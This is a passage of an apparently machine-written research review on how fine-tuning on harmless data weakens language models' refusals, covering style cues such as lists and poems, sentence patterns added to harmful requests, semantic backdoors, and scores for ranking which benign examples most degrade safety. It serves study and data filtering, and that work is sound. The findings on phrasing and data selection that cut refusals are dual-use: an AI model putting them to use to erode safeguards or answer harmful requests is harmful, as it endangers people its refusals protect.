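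Mixing in instructions without the style phrase reduced the rise for prompts in the matching style. This is good evidence that the phrase was responsible, because the subjects stayed the same while the style became rarer. It doesn't show whether the effect depends on the share of styled examples or only on their number, since both fell.

Training on lists weakened refusals of prompts in other styles the most. He et al. had already found in 2024 that harmless lists were among the examples that weaken refusals, and a list of steps may be a natural answer to many harmful requests even when nobody asks for a list. Training on the diverse instructions weakened refusals the least. These instructions shared no single style, so the model had less to associate with answering. They were also probably closer to Llama's original training data, and may have changed the model less for that reason.

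### Larger training sets and other models

For a later comparison of defenses, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples in each style without any defense. The table gives the change in ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the same style as the training data. The number in brackets is the change in a style score, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's on harmless requests in that style, after correcting for length.

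| Training style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 (+1.6) | +28.0 (+8.6) | +7.5 (+1.4) |
| Poem | +29.1 (+11.4) | +39.4 (+16.8) | +28.2 (+10.9) |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 (+12.2) | +13.2 (+2.1) | +16.0 (+2.2) |
| Code function | +11.4 (+7.5) | +36.0 (+2.0) | +2.9 (+4.8) |

Legal documents raised ASR more than any of these, by 70.5 points in Qwen and 56.7 in Llama. Two other judge models gave similar results for Llama, with rises of about 26 points for lists and 59 to 63 for legal documents.

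The effect varied a lot between models. Gemma's ASR rose by 28.2 points after training on poems but by only 2.9 after training on code functions. Qwen's fell by 6.0 points after training on Shakespearean English, the only decrease in the table. Qwen was already answering many harmful requests in that style before the training. When the researchers added matching refusals to the training data, its ASR fell by 50.5 points from the original level, so that level was at least 50.5%. The high starting rate left less room for an increase, but it doesn't explain the decrease.

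Training Llama on legal documents raised ASR by 56.7 points on harmful requests in legal style, but also by 52.3 points on the requests in their original wording and by 56.3 on average across all six styles. Legal training evidently weakened refusals in general, and the matching style added very little, so the result is probably weaker evidence for matching than it looks. It is unclear why legal documents had this effect and other styles did not.

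News training, by contrast, weakened refusals almost only on requests for news stories. It raised ASR on harmful requests of that kind by about 40 points, according to the two other judges, but by only 0.8 points on the original wording. The average rise across the six styles was only 1.6 points, so ASR on the other five must have fallen slightly on average.

A style-specific explanation predicts this confinement, whereas the legal result fits a general shift toward compliance. *DataShield* (2026) attributes the damage from benign fine-tuning mainly to such a shift and reports that the model's ability to detect harm remains intact. Both effects seem to occur in these experiments, in proportions that depend on the style.

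In an earlier version of the study, Xiao and colleagues also trained each model on an equal mixture of the four styles in the table. ASR still rose, by an average across the styles of 12.2 points in Qwen, 19.7 in Llama and 15.1 in Gemma. Each style made up only a quarter of the data, but that was still about 2,500 harmless examples. Variety may therefore help less than the result for diverse instructions suggests if each style remains common and appears only with harmless subjects.

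### A style or a trigger phrase?

In the list set, every training example that begins with the style pattern starts with the same four words. The model may have learned only to treat those words as a signal to answer, and nothing about lists. A trigger that a model learns in training and that changes its behavior when it appears in a request is called a backdoor. Attackers sometimes plant backdoors by adding examples to training data, but one could have arisen here by accident.

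A paraphrase that still asks for a list should also raise ASR if the model learned something about requests for lists, but should have little effect if it learned the exact phrase. To test this, Xiao and colleagues compared six conditions in which the harmful requests shared the training set's opening words, its style, both or neither. They used the bare word "Create" as an opening that was equally fixed but set no particular style.

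The attack success rate (ASR) rose most when the list phrase appeared in both training and testing. It still rose significantly when the harmful requests asked for a list in different words. Sharing only the opening words, without a matching style, had a considerably smaller effect. When both training and test requests began with "Create" but asked for no style, ASR rose much less than with the full list phrase. The researchers conclude that style patterns work more like "semantic backdoors" than like triggers made of particular words.

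The paraphrase result is the most convincing, because a model that had learned only the exact phrase should not have been affected by a paraphrase. The comparison with "Create" is weaker because chat models' original training already includes many requests that begin with that word, including some that they learn to refuse, so another 1,000 harmless ones may not change much. A rare, meaningless opening would be a better control.

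### How a style could become a cue

Xiao and colleagues propose that a model overexposed to harmless requests in one style comes to associate that style with harmless intent, which makes it more likely to answer any request written that way.

Before fine-tuning, Llama refuses most harmful requests largely because of what they ask for. During fine-tuning on lists, the subject changes from one example to the next, but every request has the same style and the model always answers. Training strengthens the effect of whatever in the request helps to predict the answer, and the style is the most reliable predictor. The subject of a harmful request for a list still makes a refusal more likely, but if the effect of the style has become strong enough, the model answers anyway. Once it has written the first few words of a list, it is less likely to refuse, for the reasons that Qi and colleagues gave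 in their work on shallow alignment.

A simple model shows why this would produce the observed pattern. Suppose that the odds of answering depend on three things:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer})}{P(\text{refuse})} = b + w_s s - w_h h$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the request has the training style and 0 otherwise, $h$ is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, $b$ is a general readiness to answer, and $w_s$ and $w_h$ are the model's weights for style and harm. Each harmless example with an answer raises $b$ in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of answering. If the example has the training style, it also raises $w_s$ by the same amount. The weight $w_h$ does not change, because $h$ is 0.

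Training on lists alone therefore raises both $b$ and $w_s$. A higher $b$ makes the language model comply more in every style, and a higher $w_s$ adds to this when the styles match. Replacing half the lists with style-free instructions leaves the effect on $b$ about the same but halves the effect on $w_s$. The mathematical model thus predicts that ASR will rise for every style, that it will rise more for the matching style, and that this difference will shrink as style-free data are mixed in.

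Llama already answered nearly all harmless requests before fine-tuning, so $p$ was close to 1 and $1-p$ close to 0. This left almost nothing to learn about whether to answer a harmless request for a list. The weights must have changed mostly for another reason, probably because Llama was learning to begin and format answers as GPT-4o did. The association between style and answering may be a side effect. If so, "this is a request for a list, so begin the list" describes what Llama learned better than "this is a request for a list, so it must be harmless". The difference matters because a model can answer harmful requests even though, as Cao and colleagues found in models with weakened refusals, its internal states still separate them from harmless ones.

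Other research supports the idea that models learn such associations by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes chat models that misapply normal behaviors because of incidental features of a prompt. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers traced several failures of the open model Tulu 3 to features that happened to occur together in its instruction data, and found that removing or rebalancing those data weakened the association.

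A similar effect appears when some of the training data are harmful. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing poison and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways that went beyond recipes. When the user mentioned a road trip instead, none were. The cue extended from fish recipes to the sea in general, much as the list cue extended to paraphrases. But this model had learned harmful behavior in one context, whereas Xiao and colleagues' models were trained only on harmless answers, so the comparison supports only the part of the mechanism in which models learn cues.

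### Fewer refusals or better poems?

Training on poems could also raise ASR on poem requests without changing refusals, by making the model better at writing poems that explain things. Before training, a model asked for a poem that explains how to do something dangerous might write a vague one with no usable content, which the judge would not label harmful. After training on thousands of explanatory poems, it might write one with usable instructions.

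The style scores make this plausible. In the experiment with 1,000 examples, training improved the model's answers most on the matching style, and ASR also rose most on that style. For poems, the style score rose by 11 to 17 points and ASR by 28 to 39 points across the three models.

However, skill can't explain the increases on other styles. Training on one style generally made answers in unmatched styles worse, yet ASR rose on those styles too. The larger runs also don't show a close relationship between skill and ASR. Llama's ASR on code requests rose by 36.0 points, while its style score rose by only 2.0 and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, went from 72.6% to 73.1%. Qwen became much better at Shakespearean English but complied slightly less often. Across the 12 combinations in the table, the correlation between the change in style score and the change in ASR is only about 0.2,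 although a dozen results from three different models are weak evidence.

The clearest counterexample is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After training on news stories, its style score rose by 24.3 points and its ASR by 6.3. After training on legal documents, they rose by 27.8 and 1.3. Large improvements in style therefore don't necessarily bring large increases in ASR. The model's reasoning may have protected it, or it may already have been answering so many of the requests that ASR had little room to rise. Improved skill probably contributes to the result for poems, but it poorly explains the result for code and the spread to other styles.

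Recording refusals separately would help to settle the question. Outright refusals should fall if a style has become a cue, but if the model has only become more skilled, they should stay the same while vague or failed answers turn into harmful ones. The probability of a refusal at the first token would also help, since the model has not yet written any of the list or poem. Adding refusals in the training style lowers ASR and preserves most of the gain in style, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the new refusals would block harmful answers either way.

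A more direct test would separate the wording of the request from the form of the answer. Researchers could train one model on requests for lists answered in prose, and another on plain requests answered with lists. The first model should comply more with harmful requests for lists if the wording is the cue, and the second should if skill at writing lists matters. Both models might comply more, since the wording and the form of the answer could both weaken refusals, but comparing them would show how much each contributes.

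Researchers could also change the cue inside the model. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) did this for grammar in *Mood Matters*. They found that 16 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably when the requests were phrased as commands than when they took certain other grammatical forms. In one small model, Gemma-2-2B, they identified an internal feature that responds to commands. Amplifying it turned every harmful answer to the other forms into a refusal, while amplifying random features did so in only about 18% of cases. Since the wording of the requests stayed the same, the feature itself must have influenced the refusals.

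Klerings and colleagues then retrained a base model with safety examples in varied grammatical forms. For the most vulnerable form, the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts fell from 85% to 8%. For commands, it rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because the other training data still consisted mostly of commands that the model should follow. Before this change, the command form had become a cue for refusing because the safety data contained mostly commands, whereas Xiao and colleagues propose a cue for answering. The same method would work for lists. If amplifying a feature for list requests made a model refuse fewer harmful requests that never mention a list, that would be strong evidence for a cue, because greater skill at writing lists could not easily explain it.

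## Sentence patterns that models tie to a subject

The internal feature that Klerings and colleagues amplified responds to commands in general, so grammar can affect refusals, not just particular phrases. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked whether models also learn to associate grammatical patterns with subjects, such as geography, and answer based on the pattern even when the words no longer make sense. They found such associations in models they trained for the purpose, and less clear signs in existing models. When they added text with borrowed grammatical patterns to harmful requests, refusals fell in some conditions and rose in others.

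In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) identified sentence patterns by labeling every word with its part of speech and collecting the most frequent sequences of four to eight labels. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same pattern, although the only word they share is "a". About 76% of the patterns in model-written text also occurred in pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. Models learned these patterns early in pretraining and kept them through later training.

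### The Paris question in five versions

The question "Where is Paris located?" follows the part-of-speech pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. Shaib and colleagues use it to illustrate five versions of a prompt, which keep or change the pattern and the meaning independently.

| Version | Example | Keeps the pattern | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
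| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

They report that a model answered "France" even to the version with random words. It may have recognized the pattern of a geography question, or it may have produced "France" just because that word often accompanies "Paris". To separate these explanations, they put the same names into a pattern from a different subject. Accuracy should stay the same if only the names matter and fall if the model relies on the pattern.

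They call a pattern $\tau$ spuriously predictive of a subject $d$ when it is much more frequent in that subject than in the data as a whole:

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau)$$

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 training questions are about countries, and the Paris pattern occurs in 60 of those 100 and in 10 of the other 900. It then occurs in 60% of country questions and 7% of all questions. A model that ignored the words and guessed "country" whenever the pattern occurred would be right for 60 of the 70 questions that contain it, or 86%.

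### One pattern for each relation

Real training data mix many patterns with many subjects, so Shaib and colleagues built a dataset in which each relation between two things had a single pattern. Its 21,606 training examples used Wikipedia facts about places, people, organizations and creative works, and covered 17 relations, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. The wording was deliberately neutral. For example, the sentence for the country relation said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. Only the form of the sentence indicates that the answer should be a country and not, say, a river.

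The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples and then had them complete test sentences. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with the pattern that belongs to the relation, followed by accuracy when the same names appear in a pattern from another subject.

| Version | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
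| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Accuracy was about 0.9 with the relation's own pattern, even when antonyms replaced the original words. It fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 in the first three rows with another subject's pattern. The drop was about the same in larger models and in base models without chat training. The models had evidently learned to use something about the form of the sentence.

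However, the results for random words suggest that the sequence of parts of speech was not enough on its own. In the random version of the country sentence, a place "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" something, which has the same parts of speech in the same order. If the sequence were enough, accuracy should have stayed near 0.9, but it was 0.24 at best. The antonym version keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the random version keeps only "to". The models may therefore have learned a pattern of small words, or they may use the part-of-speech pattern only when a sentence makes some sense. Zewe reported in MIT News that the models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense, which fits the Paris example but not these figures.

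The antonym test is also less severe than it sounds. In the country sentence, "have a fundamental association" became "lack a superficial detachment", but lacking a detachment roughly means being attached. The original sentence was so vague that even a true opposite would hardly need a different answer.

The same vagueness makes the drop in accuracy harder to interpret. In one example, the model completed the country sentence for the United Kingdom with "England", a reasonable answer that counted as an error because the expected answer was London. Because the wording was neutral, a model could hardly learn which relation each sentence expressed without using its form. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can create a link between form and subject, but not how much a model would rely on that link if words such as "country" or "capital" also indicated the answer.

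### Tests on existing models

To look for the same link in existing models, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a dataset that inserts examples from older language tasks into a fixed set of instructions. OLMo-2's instruction data include FlanV2. One FlanV2 task, Sentiment140, is to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Another, E-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

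The researchers could not easily tell which examples a model had seen with which instruction, so they inferred it from the model's answers. They tried each example with every instruction and treated a combination as familiar if the model answered correctly and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then reworded the instructions and tested again. With synonyms in the tweet task, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar combinations and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36.

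This sorting would produce a gap even if models had learned no link between patterns and subjects. If an instruction is confusing when paired with a certain tweet, it will probably still be confusing when synonyms replace a few of its words. The gap shows that success with one wording predicts success with a similar wording, which could happen for many reasons.

Shaib and colleagues test whether a model relies more on sentence patterns or on words by substituting antonyms or random words in familiar combinations of pattern and subject. A model that follows the pattern should remain accurate. In the tweet task, OLMo-2-7B had an accuracy of only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, so by this criterion it seems to have relied more on words.

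The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are even weaker evidence. OLMo-2 is the only model in the comparison known to have trained on these tasks, and the researchers call the results for the other two speculative. If a model wasn't trained on FlanV2, a drop in its accuracy can't come from a link it learned there. The scores are also erratic. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o did better with random words (0.89) than with synonyms (0.44). Llama 4 scored about the same on familiar and unfamiliar combinations, which the researchers interpret as memorization, but a model that understood the task would do the same. Llama 4's scores on familiar tweet combinations (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50) are all multiples of one sixth, so the sample may have been as small as six.

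### Refusals that fell and refusals that rose

If a model links certain patterns to tasks whose training data never include refusals, those patterns might make it less likely to refuse a harmful request. This would be a case of mismatched generalization, since the safety data would not cover the pattern. Shaib and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. They added text before or after each request, using a pattern from either math tasks or step-by-step reasoning tasks, the latter of which contained no refusals. Each text came in the same five versions as the Paris question. The model refused 40% of the requests without any added text.

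| Version of added text | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Math, before | Math, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The reasoning text lowered the refusal rate in nine of its ten conditions, to 2.5% in one of them. The math text raised the rate in eight of its ten, to 78.5% in one. Shaib and colleagues say the math text also lowered refusals, though less severely, but their figures show a decrease in only two conditions.

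The rise is a problem for their explanation, because math data presumably also contain few refusals. A harmful request combined with a piece of a math problem may look like the disguised requests that OLMo-2 learned to refuse from WildJailbreak examples in its training data. But it isn't clear why the reasoning text wouldn't look equally suspicious.

The differences between versions also suggest that structure was not the main cause. Placing the exact reasoning text before the request cut refusals to 2.5%, but a version with the same pattern and different words cut them only to 35.7%. The paraphrase, which breaks the pattern, cut them to 34.9%. With 1,000 requests, a 0.8-point difference is well within chance, so keeping the pattern without the exact words made no measurable difference in this comparison. However, antonyms and random words lowered refusals to about 20%, which neither the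 pattern nor the exact words can easily explain.

Other work makes it plausible that exact words matter this much. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, whose later pretraining data included artificial examples of reasoning, 83% of which opened with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout those data and retrained the model from a checkpoint. When both models were made to open their answers with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems on a math test, and one they had trained on the unedited data solved 2.4%. "Chicken" has no connection with reasoning, so the model must have learned the link from the edited data. After a similar change to a phrase used in prompts, "Think duck duck goose" became about as useful as "Think step by step".

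### Added length and odd phrasing

The extra text made every request longer and most of them stranger, and either change could affect refusals regardless of the pattern. Length alone can't explain the results, because the reasoning and math texts generally had opposite effects. The random-word version replaces words one for one, so it should be about as long as the exact text. Yet when the reasoning text came after the request, the refusal rate was 54.9% with random words and 12.9% with the exact text.

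Odd phrasing is harder to rule out. Random words before the request nearly halved refusals in the reasoning condition, but they kept the reasoning pattern, so either the pattern or the nonsense could have caused the drop. Ordinary text of the same length with an unrelated pattern would have been a useful control. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), which tests whether inserted refusal phrases mislead classifiers that screen for harmful content, includes a control of this kind by also inserting text that contains no refusal, to measure the effect of inserting anything.

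The added text may also have distracted the model from the harmful request. The exact reasoning text was an instruction, so a model could have followed it, ignored the rest of the prompt, and given a harmless answer without refusing. Shaib and colleagues measured refusals, not the attack success rate (ASR), so a refusal rate of 2.5% doesn't mean an ASR of 97.5%. They reproduce several harmful answers, though, so the model complied with at least some harmful requests. Promptfoo's *Emergent Distractor Jailbreak*, an entry in a software company's database of model vulnerabilities, attributes a similar weakness in OLMo 2 to mislabeled preference data that rewarded compliance when a request included a formatting instruction.

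### Changing the grammar of the request itself

Rewriting a request avoids these difficulties because it doesn't require adding anything. Klerings and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms. With ten attempts per request, the most vulnerable form had a success rate 15 to 71 percentage points higher than commands in all 16 models.

Commands far outnumber questions in public training data. Among English prompts that ended in one or the other, commands made up 73% in Tulu 3's instruction data and 87% in Olmo-3's. In the retraining experiment, adding refusals of harmful commands to training data without any safety examples lowered the success rate of harmful prompts from 38% to 0% for commands, but only from 90% to 85% for the most vulnerable form.

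Klerings and colleagues show that refusals can depend on the form in which a model learned them. This is better evidence that grammar affects refusals than the experiment with added text, but it doesn't test Shaib and colleagues' proposal that a form can weaken refusals because the model associates it with a subject where nobody refuses. Researchers could test this proposal by rewriting the same harmful requests in sentence patterns from subjects with and without refusals, keeping the length and how natural the wording is about equal.

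## Finding the harmless examples that weaken refusals

Researchers chose list phrases, poems and sentence patterns in advance and then tested whether they weakened refusals. Another method uses the model to score every harmless example in a dataset by how much it is likely to weaken refusals, then looks for what the high-scoring examples have in common. A developer could use these scores to remove the riskiest examples before training.

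*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) began this line of work. The researchers ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how close they were to a few harmful examples, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 closest. With Alpaca, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 71.0%, compared with only 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples.

### Closeness to harmful examples

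To find the harmless examples that weaken refusals, He and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples for comparison, each pairing a request about illegal activity with an answer that complied. They first used keywords to remove harmful requests and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, and then measured in two ways how close the remaining examples were to the harmful ones. Representation similarity compared the model's final activations at the last token of each answer. Gradient similarity compared gradients of the error on the first ten tokens of each answer, since those tokens usually show whether the model is refusing.

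The table gives ASR on 520 harmful requests, averaged over five runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 closest by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 closest by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The selected Alpaca examples weakened refusals about as much as 100 openly harmful examples, which produced an ASR of 65.8%. The figures for the whole datasets are not strictly comparable because they come from a single pass with larger batches.

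The same 100 Alpaca examples also damaged models that weren't used to choose them, but the gap between the damage they did and the damage done by random examples was smaller. For the examples chosen by activations, the gap was 58 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, 43 in Llama-2-13B, 31 in Llama-3-8B and 15 in Gemma-7B. He and colleagues used a lower learning rate for Gemma, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the trend suggests that an example's risk depends partly on the model.

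### Why the gradient score subtracts refusals

The gradient score of a harmless example $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $g(z)$ is the example's gradient scaled to length 1, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient of the harmful reference answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests. A positive product with either average means training on $z$ makes those answers more likely.

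To see why the second product matters, suppose a model had only two weights, with $g_{\text{harm}} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The second numbers are equal because a harmful answer and a refusal of the same request share some features, such as their subject. Only the first number separates complying from refusing. Four harmless examples might score as follows.

| Example | $g(z)$ | $g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}}$ | $g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$ | Score |
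|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 1.00 | −0.72 |

C has the highest score of the four because training on it makes refusals much less likely, even though it is the furthest from harmful answers. B strengthens harmful answers and refusals equally, so the first product alone makes it look riskier than it is.

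Something like this seems to happen in practice. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by the first product alone, the 100 lowest-ranked examples produced an attack success rate of 53.1% and the 100 highest-ranked produced 46.6%. On Dolly the ranking was nearly reversed, with 47.9% for the lowest-ranked examples and 4.9% for the highest. Subtracting the second product corrected the order on both datasets. The rates for the lowest- and highest-ranked examples became 3.8% and 66.5% on Alpaca, and 17.5% and 53.3% on Dolly.

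However, the ranking is sensitive to the number and topic of the reference examples. In one test, using five harmful examples instead of ten cut the ASR for the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%. Using hate speech instead of illegal activity also gave a weaker ranking of Alpaca, with an ASR of 40.2% for the top 100 and 11.1% for the bottom.

The lowest-scoring examples are the useful ones for a developer. On the math problems in GSM8K, training on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the attack success rate to 53.4%, while training on the 100 lowest-scoring raised it to 19.4%. Accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0% with the highest-scoring examples and to 19.2% with the lowest-scoring. The safer examples may have taught the model less math, but both accuracy gains are small and the runs varied by one or two points.

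### Lists and math

The top-ranked examples were ordinary. They included requests for ways to stay motivated, activities for children and the names of three planets. In Alpaca, all the top examples by activations had answers formatted as lists or bullet points. Of the top 100 by gradients, 45 were requests for a list, and about half of the top Dolly answers began like a list. When the reference examples were hate speech, 32 of the top 100 from Alpaca were math or unit conversions.

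He et al. then tested the formats without the ranking. A random sample of 100 lists from Alpaca raised ASR to 39.4%, and a random sample of 100 math examples raised it to 56.3%. Rewriting only the answers in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by starting them with "1.", raised ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%.

When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama on lists, both the wording of the requests and the form of the answers changed. The rewriting test kept the requests the same, so the form of the answers can evidently weaken refusals even when the requests don't contain a phrase like "create a list of". This is probably because a model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

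Format doesn't account for the whole effect, though. The Alpaca examples ranked highest by activations were also all lists, but they raised ASR to 71.0%, compared with 39.4% for random lists. The amount of gradient similarity is also a poor guide to the damage. On average, the cosine similarity to the harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples, where 0 means unrelated. Yet random GSM8K problems raised ASR to 41.0%, slightly more than random lists did.

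These results also don't hold generally. Math training seldom weakened refusals in the newer models that Cao and colleagues tested, and Guo and colleagues found that ranking examples by gradient made little difference. He and colleagues updated all the weights of a 2023 model, whose refusals may have been unusually easy to weaken in this way.

### Outliers

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found equally damaging examples without comparing them to anything harmful. They scored each example by its self-influence, $g(z) \cdot g(z)$, the squared length of its gradient. A large value means that training on the example would change the model a lot, which tends to happen with mislabeled or otherwise unusual data.

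At first this selected mostly very short answers. More than 90% of the top examples had them, such as a trivia question answered with a song title. Models trained on these examples complied with harmful requests but often in just a word or two, which limited the harm. Guan and colleagues therefore added a term for the length of the answer $a$:

$$\text{score}(z) = \log(g(z) \cdot g(z) + 1) + \log(\text{len}(a) + 1)$$

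They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 examples and had GPT-4 rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). When the examples came from Alpaca, the average rating was 3.47 for the outliers, 3.52 for examples chosen by the gradient score and 1.13 for random examples. With Dolly, the ratings were 3.71, 3.40 and 1.21, in the same order.

Screening the text would not have caught the outliers. Three open moderation models flagged 91 to 95 of 100 openly harmful examples but none of the 100 outliers.

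The two selections did similar damage but use different information. He et al. scale every gradient to the same length, so only its direction counts, whereas self-influence measures only its length. An example could have a very long gradient that points away from harmful answers. The selections might still overlap if the same cause makes a gradient long and points it toward harmful answers. For instance, an answer that begins very differently from the chat model's usual answers would probably have a long gradient and might also push the model away from its usual refusals.

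### Drift and compliance

Two scoring methods from 2026 use more elaborate references than a few harmful gradients. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. They then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get a danger direction and a safety direction, respectively.

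They then tracked Qwen3-8B's weights during training on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. By the time they had moved 6 units along the danger direction, a safety rating of the model's answers had fallen only from about 5 to 4. The rating then dropped below 1, even though the drift had slowed. The model's refusals seem to have held until the weights had moved a certain distance.

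The parameter-drift score measures how much one example contributes to this movement:

$$\text{drift}(z) = \sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert} \cdot \left(\hat{V}_{\text{danger},m} - \hat{V}_{\text{safety},m}\right)$$

$\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change that one training step on $z$ would make to the weight matrix $m$, and the two $\hat{V}$ terms are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, scaled to length 1. The subtraction follows the same idea as in the gradient score. Here, though, the directions come from complete training runs, so they take more compute to obtain but probably depend less on the choice of a few examples.

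*DataShield* measures activations instead of changes in weights. At each layer $l$ it defines a compliance direction

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_l(x_i, y_i^{\text{accept}}) - h_l(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}})\right]$$

where $h_l$ is the average activation over an answer to the harmful request $x_i$, and $y_i^{\text{accept}}$ and $y_i^{\text{refuse}}$ are a compliant answer and a refusal. The method then chooses the layer where this direction best separates the two kinds of answer, which is the one where most of the variation along $v_l$ lies between the groups and not within them. An example's score is the shift that it produces along the direction at that layer. No gradients are needed, so the scores should be cheaper to compute.

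### How well the scores predict damage

Wang and colleagues tested several scores in the same way. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by each score, took five bands of 1,000 examples from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each band. They did this with three models, which gave six combinations of dataset and model. If a score is good, the attack success rate (ASR) should be high for the top band and fall steadily to a low rate for the bottom band.

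| Score | Average ASR gap between top and bottom bands (points) | Combinations with a steady decline |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter drift, first set of harmful data | 55.3 | 5 of 6 |
| Parameter drift, second set of harmful data | 44.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Safety rating by a separate model | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Gradient score | 6.7 | 1 of 6 |
| Self-influence with length term | 6.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Representation similarity | 0.6 | 0 of 6 |

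The results suggest that the outliers are not the same examples as those closest to harmful data. On Dolly with Qwen3-8B, the top band by self-influence gave an ASR of 48.4%, while the top band by gradient score gave 3.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the order was reversed, at 22.9% and 56.6%. Such large differences would be surprising if the two bands contained mostly the same examples, although ASR after fine-tuning can vary considerably between runs.

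The comparison is a little unfair because both older scores were designed to find the 100 most damaging examples, not to rank a whole dataset. A score can be good at finding those examples and still rank the full dataset badly. But a developer who wants to filter data needs a ranking that is accurate beyond the first 100 examples.

The third row of the table suggests that risk is at least partly visible in the text. The separate model read each example and rated its safety, without any information about the model that would train on it. Its ratings separated the riskiest examples from the safest nearly as well as parameter drift did, but they were poor in the middle of the ranking. Some of the riskiest examples in Alpaca and Dolly probably touch on sensitive subjects, but mildly enough that moderation tools pass them.

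Wang and colleagues did not include *DataShield* in their test. *DataShield* reports its own experiments on three models and the same two datasets, in which its score separated high-risk from low-risk subsets. The evidence for parameter drift is more detailed because it covers the whole ranking and extends to models that did not produce the scores. Scores from Qwen3-8B correctly ordered the bands for Qwen3-32B, where the attack success rate fell from 28.9% to 2.0% across the bands.

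The methods also differ in the kind of data they flag as risky. According to *DataShield*, open-ended questions do more damage, and their answers tend to be long. Gradient methods without a length adjustment favor very short answers. Wang and colleagues found this bias in their own score, and when they removed the scaling by length, the gap between the top and bottom bands on Dolly fell from 68.7 points to 12.5.

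### Spoken questions that sound innocent

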